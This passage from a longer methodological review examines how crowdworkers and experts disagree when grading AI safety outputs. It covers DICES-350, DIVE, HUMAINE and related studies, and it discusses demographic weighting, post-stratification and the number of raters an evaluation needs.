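Crowdworkers can also disagree widely when they have a detailed scoring guide. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI assistants support users' control over their own lives, for example by leaving important decisions to them. A language model, o3, started each reply at ten points and deducted some for each fault it found from a list. To check its scores, the researchers had 468 Prolific workers grade 900 of the replies using similar materials, averaging 5.2 workers per reply. The study included attention checks.

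Krippendorff's alpha was 0.32 between one worker and the mean of the other workers who graded the same reply, and 0.58 between o3 and the workers' mean. The model therefore matched the crowd's average better than a typical worker did.

Some of that advantage comes from the noise in individual workers' scores. If alpha behaves roughly like a correlation here, 0.32 implies that two workers' scores correlate at only about 0.2. A grader who tracked the workers' shared view perfectly would then correlate at about 0.75 with the mean of five workers' scores, because that mean is still noisy. By this estimate, o3 tracked the shared view much better than a typical worker did but missed part of it.

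The study had no expert panel, so its results don't show whether o3 or the crowd was closer to expert opinion. Sturgeon and colleagues inspected some of the disagreements and tended to agree with o3, but they had designed the rubric, so this is weak evidence that the workers were wrong. They recommend recruiting evaluators with relevant expertise, such as professional educators to judge whether an assistant encourages learning.

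### Company policy and thresholds for harm

Part of the disagreement in DICES-350 probably comes from the experts' knowledge of company policy. In one conversation, a user celebrating the Fourth of July offered to set off a firework for the chatbot, which said it liked the sound of a Catherine wheel. The gold label was "unsafe" because fireworks are regulated goods. Few people outside the company would guess that its policy covers a friendly chat about fireworks. The low correlation for policy violations fits this explanation.

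Wang and colleagues inferred this from the labels without asking the raters for their reasons, and the dataset has no information about the experts' backgrounds. A simple experiment would be to give a random half of the raters the full policy. If their labels moved towards the gold labels, lack of knowledge would have been part of the problem. If they understood the policy but still didn't consider the fireworks chat unsafe, the remaining gap would be a difference of opinion.

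Experts may also need less evidence of harm before they call a reply unsafe. This would explain why the crowd was more lenient in 30 of the 34 percentage points of disagreement. Similarly, crowdworkers gave higher average empathy ratings than experts on most questions. If the threshold were the only difference, a developer could correct for it by acting when, say, 30% of crowdworkers objected rather than a majority.

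A rough calculation suggests that a lower cutoff would help only a little. Suppose the crowd's average ratings follow two bell curves of equal width, one for replies with a "safe" gold label and one for replies with an "unsafe" label. The crowd's majority called 8% of the first group and 40% of the second unsafe, which puts the centres 1.15 standard deviations apart. The best cutoff is halfway between them and would match the gold label on 72% of replies, compared with 66% now. Most of the disagreement would remain, because the crowd and the experts were often worried about different replies. Aroyo and colleagues released the individual ratings, so researchers can check this estimate.

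### How the question changes what people flag

Some of the gap could also come from the wording of the task. Röttger and colleagues' experiment with hateful posts showed that full guidelines can greatly increase agreement among workers. In safety grading, the clearest evidence comes from a study that asked the same people two versions of a question. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a Strange Pic*, had 637 Prolific workers rate AI-generated images on a scale from 0 to 4. The workers said how harmful they found each image and how harmful other people would find it:

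| Raters | Harm to themselves | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |

Every group rated harm to others higher than harm to themselves. The wording also affected how much the groups differed. The gap between Black and White raters was 0.39 points when they answered for themselves and 0.19 when they answered for others. If a project asks only whether an image is "harmful", each rater has to decide whether that means harmful to themselves or to others.

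The workers also left 5,372 comments, which show other ways they interpreted the task. Some treated a distorted face as disturbing or as a sign of pain, although the instructions didn't mention image quality. Others judged the text prompt that produced the image, despite instructions to focus on the image. The researchers claim in the abstract that guidelines influence which images people flag, but they didn't compare different guidelines, so the comments only make that claim plausible.

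Agreement can be very high when the rubric is narrow. In *SafeStart* (2026), two annotators judged whether 587 AI replies carried out a harmful request, for example by supplying steps or code. A reply counted as harmful even if it included warnings. Their kappa was 0.93. The subject and the variety of the replies may partly explain this agreement, as with the chemical and biological safety panel. A rubric this narrow also leaves out most of what the DICES raters had to consider. It would not help raters judge the chatbot's answer to the question about Asian people, because that answer contained no instructions.

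### Do crowds notice harms that experts miss?

Wang and colleagues question the usual view of experts as the standard, arguing that crowdworkers have their own expertise, drawn from their lives and communities. They cite a study by Patton and co-authors in which community members recognised gang-related objects in Twitter images that specially trained social work students had missed. If safety experts have similar blind spots, some of the crowd's disagreements with the gold labels reveal problems the experts missed.

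DICES-350 offers little support for this. Only about 14 of its 350 conversations (4%) had a reply that the experts passed but most of the crowd objected to. Some of those objections may be mistakes, since Oesterling and colleagues found raters who marked good replies unsafe because the user had said something harmful.

A majority vote can hide a smaller group's warning, though. In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully said it would be there when the user returned. Among Black raters, 71% called the reply unsafe, compared with 70% of Latine raters, 59% of Asian raters and 44% of White raters, so a majority vote among White raters alone would not have labelled it "unsafe". The experts' gold label was also "unsafe", but the example shows how much a crowd's verdict can depend on who is in it.

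*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) used what appear to be largely the same image ratings as *Just a Strange Pic*. About 1,000 images each had labels from an average of 32 crowdworkers and five experts trained in safety policy. For 25% of the images, the experts' verdict was "safe" and the crowd's was "unsafe". This disagreement was most common for bias, including stereotypes. For violence, the crowd often saw no harm in images that the experts called unsafe.

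The scoring method may have inflated the 25%. The experts chose between "safe", "unsafe" and "unsure", while the crowdworkers gave their two ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. Rastogi and colleagues took the higher of each worker's two ratings and used the most common result as the crowd's score. A worker who felt no harm but expected others to be slightly offended therefore counted as having seen some harm. The experts were not asked about other people's reactions.

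The two datasets also show opposite results on bias. Experts cited bias more often than the crowd did in the chatbot conversations, but the crowd saw bias in images that the experts passed. The questions may explain part of this. For bias, DICES raters had to judge whether a conversation incited hatred against a person or group, which is a strict standard, while the image raters only had to say how harmful or offensive they found a picture. Differences in the experts' policies or between text and images could also contribute.

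It is also unclear whether the crowd's extra objections came from personal experience or were made on behalf of others. In *Just a Strange Pic*, women's ratings for themselves and for others were closer together than men's. This difference barely changed when the researchers removed 350 sexual and gender-related images, so it didn't depend on women seeing their own gender depicted. For one image whose prompt included a racial slur against Black people, every non-Black rater said it was unsafe and every Black rater said it was safe.

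The image results are still a good reason to have experts look again at what the crowd flags, particularly for stereotypes. A fair test would show the experts the crowd's reasons, but not how many people gave them, and count how often the experts changed their labels. It should include some images that few people flagged, to check whether the experts would defer to any objection. If the experts now agreed that an image broke the policy, they had missed a violation the first time. If they agreed that it was offensive but allowed by the policy, the crowd may have found a gap in the policy.

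### Who grades AI outputs in practice

Companies use different experts for different safety questions. Google's researchers got the DICES gold labels from in-house policy staff, while OpenAI's 2025 review of sensitive conversations used psychiatrists and psychologists. Recent benchmarks often use language models for most of the grading and people to check a sample.

Those automated judges disagree with one another too. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests AI systems that look up documents before answering, compared three of them. The kappas between pairs of judges were 0.47, 0.48 and 0.66, although broad trends stayed similar when averaged over many replies. A judge can also rank replies much as experts do but give them higher scores. In Jin and colleagues' study of dangerous chemical and biological information, the automated judge's scores for how well a model had resisted an attacker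 correlated with the experts' average at 0.78, but were about 24 points higher on a 100-point scale. The gap was largest for the conversations that the experts considered worst.

Human checks of automated judges often discard some of the disagreement between people. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a mental health benchmark, had two domain experts independently decide whether replies were harmful. It measured each expert's agreement with the automated judge after excluding replies that expert marked as neutral. This removes replies the expert couldn't easily classify, so the remaining 90 or so were probably easier than the full sample, but kappa between the judge and the experts was still only 0.33 to 0.39.

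*StereoTales* (2026) compared 23 language models with people's average harmfulness ratings for 1,580 associations between social groups and traits. It also reported the spread of the human ratings.

The studies with several human labels per item treated disagreement in different ways:

| Study or dataset | Human graders | Treatment of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 123 crowdworkers; one expert, with others verifying | Keeps every crowd rating but only one gold label |
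| MultiPref | Two crowdworkers and two experts per pair | Keeps all four votes; the official label is their majority |
| Sturgeon and colleagues | 468 crowdworkers | Compares the judge with the average |
| Jin and colleagues | Three experts | Reports agreement and compares the judge with the average |
| *MHSafeEval* | Two experts | Excludes neutral verdicts and adds a consensus set |
| Rastogi and colleagues | About 32 crowdworkers and five experts per image | Compares the most common label in each group |

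MultiPref's official label combines the judgements of the two groups that the dataset was designed to separate. It also hides a lot of disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that in about 39% of the pairs, annotators preferred different replies and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. A researcher who downloads only the official labels can't tell these pairs from unanimous ones.

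Rastogi and colleagues' images come closest to allowing a comparison of full distributions, since each has several expert labels and many from the crowd. But the two groups used different scales, so comparing them requires deciding which crowd ratings count as "unsafe". Having the experts also answer the crowd's questions would remove that problem. With five experts per image, the comparison would still be too noisy to show much about a single image, but averaging over 1,000 images could show whether the crowd was systematically stricter or more divided than the experts.

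## Does agreement with experts make crowd grading representative?

A developer might screen crowdworkers until their labels match an expert panel's, then report the results as human judgements of its system's safety. The match shows that the workers resemble the panel, but not that they resemble the system's users or the wider public, because companies choose experts for their training rather than to represent other people.

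Total variation distance puts limits on what a match with experts can show. With C for the crowd, E for the experts and T for the target population:

|TV(E, T) − TV(C, E)| ≤ TV(C, T) ≤ TV(E, T) + TV(C, E)

In the antidepressant example, the psychiatrists were unanimous and the public split 60–40, a gap of 40 points. If screening brings the crowd within five points of the psychiatrists, the crowd will be at least 35 points from the public.

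If 97% of the public would call the reply unsafe, the same screened crowd would differ from the public by at most eight points. Matching experts is therefore good evidence of representativeness only where experts and the public agree, and a developer has to ask the public to find out where they do.

### Whose judgement does a safety question need?

Representation isn't always the right goal. Suppose a man who takes lithium asks a chatbot what to take for a headache, and it recommends ibuprofen. Ibuprofen can raise lithium in the blood to toxic levels, but few people outside medicine know this. If 85% of a perfectly representative sample call the reply safe, the result accurately reflects public opinion, but the reply is still dangerous. Those people call it safe because they don't know about the interaction, not because they have a different opinion about safety.

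Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) say in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a short course for survey researchers, that expertise matters more than representativeness on niche tasks. They also point out that projects with about three labels per item can't make the raters of any single item representative. The lithium case supports relying on experts to judge how likely the combination is to injure someone, but not to decide how much risk a chatbot should accept in exchange for more useful answers.

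Sorting safety questions by whose judgement they need shows when agreement with experts is the right test:

| Question | Whose judgement is wanted | What a match with experts shows |
|---|---|---|
| Could this advice injure someone? | Clinicians | Workers can recognise the danger |
| Does the reply break the developer's policy? | People who know the policy | Workers apply the rule correctly |
| Is the reply offensive? | Users and the people it describes | Little, unless experts react as those people do |
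| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | The people who would bear it | Little |

When a question mixes fact and opinion, a project can split it. For example, clinicians could list what might go wrong and how likely it is, and a representative group could then judge whether the reply is acceptable given those facts. The clinicians' wording might steer the answers, so showing two versions of it to random halves of the group would be sensible.

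When raters judge offensiveness, even a perfect sample of the public can outvote the people a reply is about. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the population, and 90% of its members find a reply harmful, compared with 30% of everyone else. The overall share is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3, or 33%, so a majority vote labels the reply as not harmful. Eckman and colleagues give the example of anti-gay tweets that a straight majority might rate as safe. A developer who wants the views of the people affected has to define them as a target population and recruit enough of them to measure their opinion separately.

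### How much does a rater's background matter?

The make-up of a crowd wouldn't matter if people from different backgrounds gave the same labels. The most detailed evidence on AI-generated images comes from DIVE, the dataset that supplied the ratings of harm to oneself and to others described earlier. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 23 to 25 people for each of 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity.

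The table shows the probability that a random member of one group rates an image as more harmful than a random member of another. A value of 0.5 means no difference.

| Comparison | Harm to oneself | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women above men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black raters above White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Ages 18–27 above ages 44 and over | 0.503 | 0.502 |

The differences by gender and ethnicity are statistically significant but small. If ratings followed bell curves, a value of 0.57 would mean that the average Black rater was a quarter of a standard deviation above the average White rater. Ethnicity would then explain about 1.5% of the variation among people in those two groups. The age difference is too small to matter, regardless of its p-value.

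The researchers learned somewhat more from combinations of characteristics than from single ones. They divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else, so a value above 1 means members agree more with one another than with outsiders. The ratio was 1.12 for Black raters as a whole but 1.39 for Black raters aged 18 to 27. Agreement across all raters was only 0.24, so members of even the most cohesive group probably disagreed a great deal with one another.

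The researchers simulated small panels to see how such differences might affect an evaluation. They repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, then counted the images that the group's panel usually flagged and the other panel usually passed. Of 450 images that might show bias, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the other panels passed. But only about six people from each ethnic group had rated each image, so the repeated draws mostly picked the same people. Some of the gap may come from which people happened to rate an image.

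The choice of images complicates the earlier finding that raters trained in safety policy passed many images the crowd considered harmful. Rastogi and colleagues selected the images from a larger collection, favouring ones on which the trained raters were split or had disagreed with the person who submitted the image as unsafe. Largely for that reason, the trained raters had flagged only 24% of the selected images by majority vote, compared with about 53% of the original collection by the paper's own counts. DIVE is therefore useful for finding the kinds of harm trained raters might miss, but poor for estimating how often they miss them. The researchers also didn't record the trained raters' demographics, so they can't tell whether the gap between these raters and the crowd comes from training or background.

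Demographics do even less to predict an individual's ratings. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on ratings from five datasets, including DICES-350. Together, the datasets contained 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people in the United States, who had judged the safety, offensiveness, politeness, intimacy or sentiment of texts. Some versions of the model were given only the text, while others were also given the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), a number identifying the rater, or both.

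Demographic details slightly improved predictions for raters who had also appeared in the training data, but added almost nothing for new raters. For the raters seen in training, each person's identifying number improved predictions much more than demographics did. The small improvement from demographics came mainly from people whose combination of characteristics was unique in the test data, so the model had apparently used the details to recognise individuals and learned little about how groups differ.

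This is strong evidence against guessing someone's labels from a demographic profile, but it doesn't show that groups give the same labels on average. Orlikowski and colleagues tested what a model could learn and didn't measure how much of the variation demographics explain. DICES-350 also has only 104 raters, so the model had few people in each group to learn from.

DIVE offers limited evidence that a language model can fill gaps in a crowd by answering as a member of a missing group. Telling a small model each group's demographics raised its average correlation with that group's ratings from 0.02 to 0.23. But the model barely tracked human ratings to begin with, and correlations rose by similar amounts for every group. A better test would be whether the model predicts young Black women's ratings better when the prompt describes them than when it describes older White men.

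### Correcting the mix of raters

A characteristic that barely predicts individual labels can still shift the overall result. Suppose graduates make up 70% of a crowd but 35% of the target population, and 40% of graduates and 60% of other people would flag a reply as unsafe. The share of the crowd flagging it is 0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60, or 46%. In the population it is 0.35 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.60, or 53%. Education explains less than 4% of the variation in individual labels here, but the crowd's excess of graduates moves the estimate by seven points and reverses the majority.

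Researchers can fix the mix during recruitment with quotas, by admitting 35 graduates and 65 other people. Or they can fix it afterwards with post-stratification, which gives each rater a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the crowd:

| Group | Share of crowd | Share of population | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 70% | 35% | 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.50 |
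| Others | 30% | 65% | 0.65 / 0.30 = 2.17 |

Both methods give 53%, but weighting makes the estimate less precise because it relies more heavily on fewer people. A standard approximation for the effective number of raters is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each rater's weight. For 100 raters with these weights, the effective number is 63.

With several characteristics, the groups quickly become too small to weight one by one. Eckman and colleagues describe two common solutions. Raking adjusts the weights until the totals for each characteristic match the population's, without requiring every combination to match. Multilevel regression with post-stratification estimates opinion in each small group with a statistical model, then combines the estimates according to each group's share of the population.

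Weighting helps only if the chosen characteristics are related to the labels, and that relationship can change from task to task. In DIVE, women rated images as more harmful than men did. However, *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) reports that men gave a collection of Reddit comments a higher average offensiveness rating than women did, at 1.77 against 1.58 on a five-point scale. A crowd with too many men could therefore make average ratings too high or too low, so researchers should measure group differences for each task.

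Mehrotra and colleagues argue for estimating each group's average separately and keeping the results apart. Their method combines a language model's ratings with a small number of human ones and spends more of the budget for human ratings on groups whose ratings the model predicts badly. For offensiveness, the average error for people aged 50 and over was 5.2 percentage points with this method, compared with 5.6 when the budget was spread evenly. Across all three age groups, though, the error was 6.0 points, compared with 3.9. Spending more on one group is worthwhile if the developer particularly needs that group's view, but it can make the estimates less accurate overall.

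### What weighting can't repair

Quotas and weights both rely on the assumption that, within each group, the people who signed up and passed the screening have the same opinions as those who didn't. Suppose that 60% of all non-graduates would flag the reply, but only 50% of those who pass the qualification test would. The weighted estimate is then 0.35 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.50, or 46.5%, instead of 53%. A quota gives the same wrong estimate because it fills the non-graduate places with people who passed.

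A test of agreement with experts is likely to violate this assumption, and attention checks sometimes do too. Labels from rejected applicants in each group would show how large the violation is.

Weighting also can't restore a group that screening has removed entirely. DIVE's raters needed at least a technical or community college education, so no weight can bring in people who stopped at high school. Very small groups are nearly as big a problem. For *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) recruited Mechanical Turk workers to label election posts, requiring the platform's "master" status, more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 95%. Of the 34 who took part, 24 were men and only two were under 35. If under-35s made up 30% of the target population, weighting would give each of those two people 15% of the total weight.

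That crowd's age profile is surprising, because Eckman and colleagues cite research showing that crowdworkers are generally younger, more educated and lower paid than the public. Requiring a long record may have favoured older workers, but the study has no unscreened group for comparison. The crowd's makeup could also have a large effect on individual posts. Each post had three workers, so if they were assigned at random, about a third of the posts would have had only men.

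### Copying labels from missing groups

PAIR, short for Population-Aligned Instance Replication, applies post-stratification to training data by duplicating labels. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested it on 3,000 tweets with an invented population. Half of the population was less likely than the original annotators to call a tweet offensive (type A), and half was more likely (type B). In one training set, each tweet had labels from six people of type A and three of type B. The method then works as follows:

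1. Divide each type's share of the population by its share of the labels, which gives 0.75 for type A and 1.5 for type B.
2. Multiply both weights by 4/3 to get the whole numbers 1 and 2.
3. Keep one copy of each type A label and two copies of each type B label, so that each type has six.

The researchers trained models on the balanced, unbalanced and adjusted labels, then compared the predicted probabilities with the share of annotators who had called each tweet offensive. Models trained on unbalanced labels did worse as the difference between the two types grew. Models trained on adjusted labels did about as well as those trained on balanced labels. The models' F1 scores, which measure how well they predict a single yes-or-no label, hardly differed, so a developer who checked only F1 would have missed the problem.

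PAIR didn't help with hate speech, except for some signs of improvement on tweets that divided the original annotators. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of hate speech and the design of their simulation. A more specific cause may be the formula for their error measure. If none of the original annotators called a tweet hateful, type A people can't be any less likely to do so, but type B people can be up to 30 points more likely. The share of the simulated population that would call the tweet hateful is then above zero, but the formula still compares predictions with the original share of zero, so it penalises a model that learns the population's view correctly.

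The simulation shows that the adjustment works when researchers know exactly which characteristic divides people, which they rarely do in real projects. Copying labels also adds no new opinions. The twelve adjusted labels per tweet come from nine people and carry about as much information as eight equally weighted labels, so a confidence interval based on twelve would be too narrow. When people grade a finished system, researchers can apply the weights directly instead of copying labels.

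### Prolific's HUMAINE evaluation

The largest attempt to weight human grades of AI systems comes from Prolific, the company that supplied participants for many of the studies described so far. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 language models. The participants came from 22 groups defined by country and age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. They then picked a winner or a tie overall and on four narrower qualities, one of which was trust, ethics and safety.

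The researchers converted these choices into scores with a model of the chance that system A beats system B:

P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

Here η is A's advantage and ν reflects how readily people choose a tie. The advantage includes adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics, which the researchers averaged according to each group's share of the population. They didn't weight by gender or education. Because the model adds the three adjustments together, it can't represent a preference specific to a combination such as young Black participants, the kind of combination that stood out in DIVE.

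Age made the most difference to the rankings. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One of Mistral's models came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Some of this movement is noise, since many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, but noise alone is unlikely to explain why age mattered about twice as much as the other characteristics. A crowd of young raters could therefore choose a different winner from the public, even if they rated carefully.

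The evaluation was much less informative about safety. Participants chose a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% for the overall winner. About 72% of the conversations were requests for information, on subjects such as health, sport and cooking, and probably gave most models little opportunity to behave badly. Representative raters can't make up for that. Petrova and colleagues recommend more specialised scenarios for safety.

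All three authors work at Prolific, which sells access to the kind of participants the paper recommends, and the paper criticises a rival approach for relying on self-selected users. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the company has released the data. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), a separate paper, has already used HUMAINE data to study how preferences differ between groups. It gives the size of the collection as 174,000 votes on 33 models.

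The HUMAINE paper doesn't compare Prolific's participants with people outside the platform, and the commercial interest matters most for that comparison. Prolific's participants are self-selected too, because they chose to join a paid research platform. The results show how groups on Prolific differ from one another, but not how its older participants differ from older people who would never sign up. A fair test would show the same conversations to people drawn at random from the population and compare their answers with the weighted ones.

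### How many raters and replies does a comparison need?

Even a representative group has to be large enough to give a stable answer. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the share of a system's replies that people consider unsafe. The variation in labels splits into replies, raters and a residual, as it did for the psychiatrists' scores. If the work is spread evenly, the variance of the estimate is:

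V = V(replies) / I + V(raters) / R + V(residual) / N

I is the number of replies, R is the number of raters and N is the total number of labels. Adding replies shrinks the first and last terms but does not change the middle one. Suppose the share of replies that each rater flags as unsafe has a standard deviation of 0.15 across raters, so a fairly strict rater might flag 45% of replies where a typical one flags 30%. With ten raters, the error from this variation is 0.15/√10, or 0.047, however many replies they grade. With a hundred raters, it is 0.015.

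It is therefore usually better to have many people grade a few replies each. The table assumes 10,000 labels on 1,000 replies, with a variance of 0.06 between replies and a residual of 0.13:

| Raters | Replies per rater | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 4.8 points |
| 100 | 100 | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.0 point |

Adding more raters of the same kind doesn't correct a poor mix, though. In the graduate example, the mix alone put the estimate off by seven points. With more than about five raters, that error is larger than the error from differences in strictness, so a project with 100 raters would gain more from fixing the mix than from doubling the number of raters.

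Comparing two systems is harder if a different crowd rates each one, because one crowd may be stricter by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five points at the 5% significance level, the standard error of the difference must be about 1.8 points. With separate crowds, that takes at least 140 raters per system, even with unlimited replies. With 200 raters per system and five labels per reply, it would take about 1,500 prompts, assuming the gap between the systems has a standard deviation of 0.30 across prompts.

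The comparison needs far fewer ratings when the same people grade both systems, because each rater's general strictness cancels out. Raters still differ in how large they think the gap between the systems is. If their views of the gap have a standard deviation of 0.05, then 50 raters and about 525 prompts are enough, with five raters grading both replies to each prompt. The developer should run a small pilot to measure these values, since they could be quite different for another task.

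Even with this cancellation, an unrepresentative crowd can pick the wrong winner. If older people prefer one system and younger people the other, as HUMAINE suggests can happen, the result depends on the crowd's mix of ages, so quotas or weights are still necessary.

Decisions about individual replies need far more labels, because errors on one reply can't average out against errors on another. Weerasooriya, Luger and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective Crowd Disagreements for Subjective Data*, note that most datasets have three to ten annotators per item, which they consider far too few to represent a population. To get larger samples, they cluster posts with similar wording or similar splits of opinion and pool the labels within each cluster. But the extra labels still come from the same kind of worker, and pooling can hide the one post in a cluster that a particular group finds harmful.

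A developer who can't afford 100 raters for every reply could ask a representative group about a sample of replies and use the results to write a policy. Trained workers could then apply that policy to the rest. Agreement with people who know the policy well would be the right test of the workers' grading.
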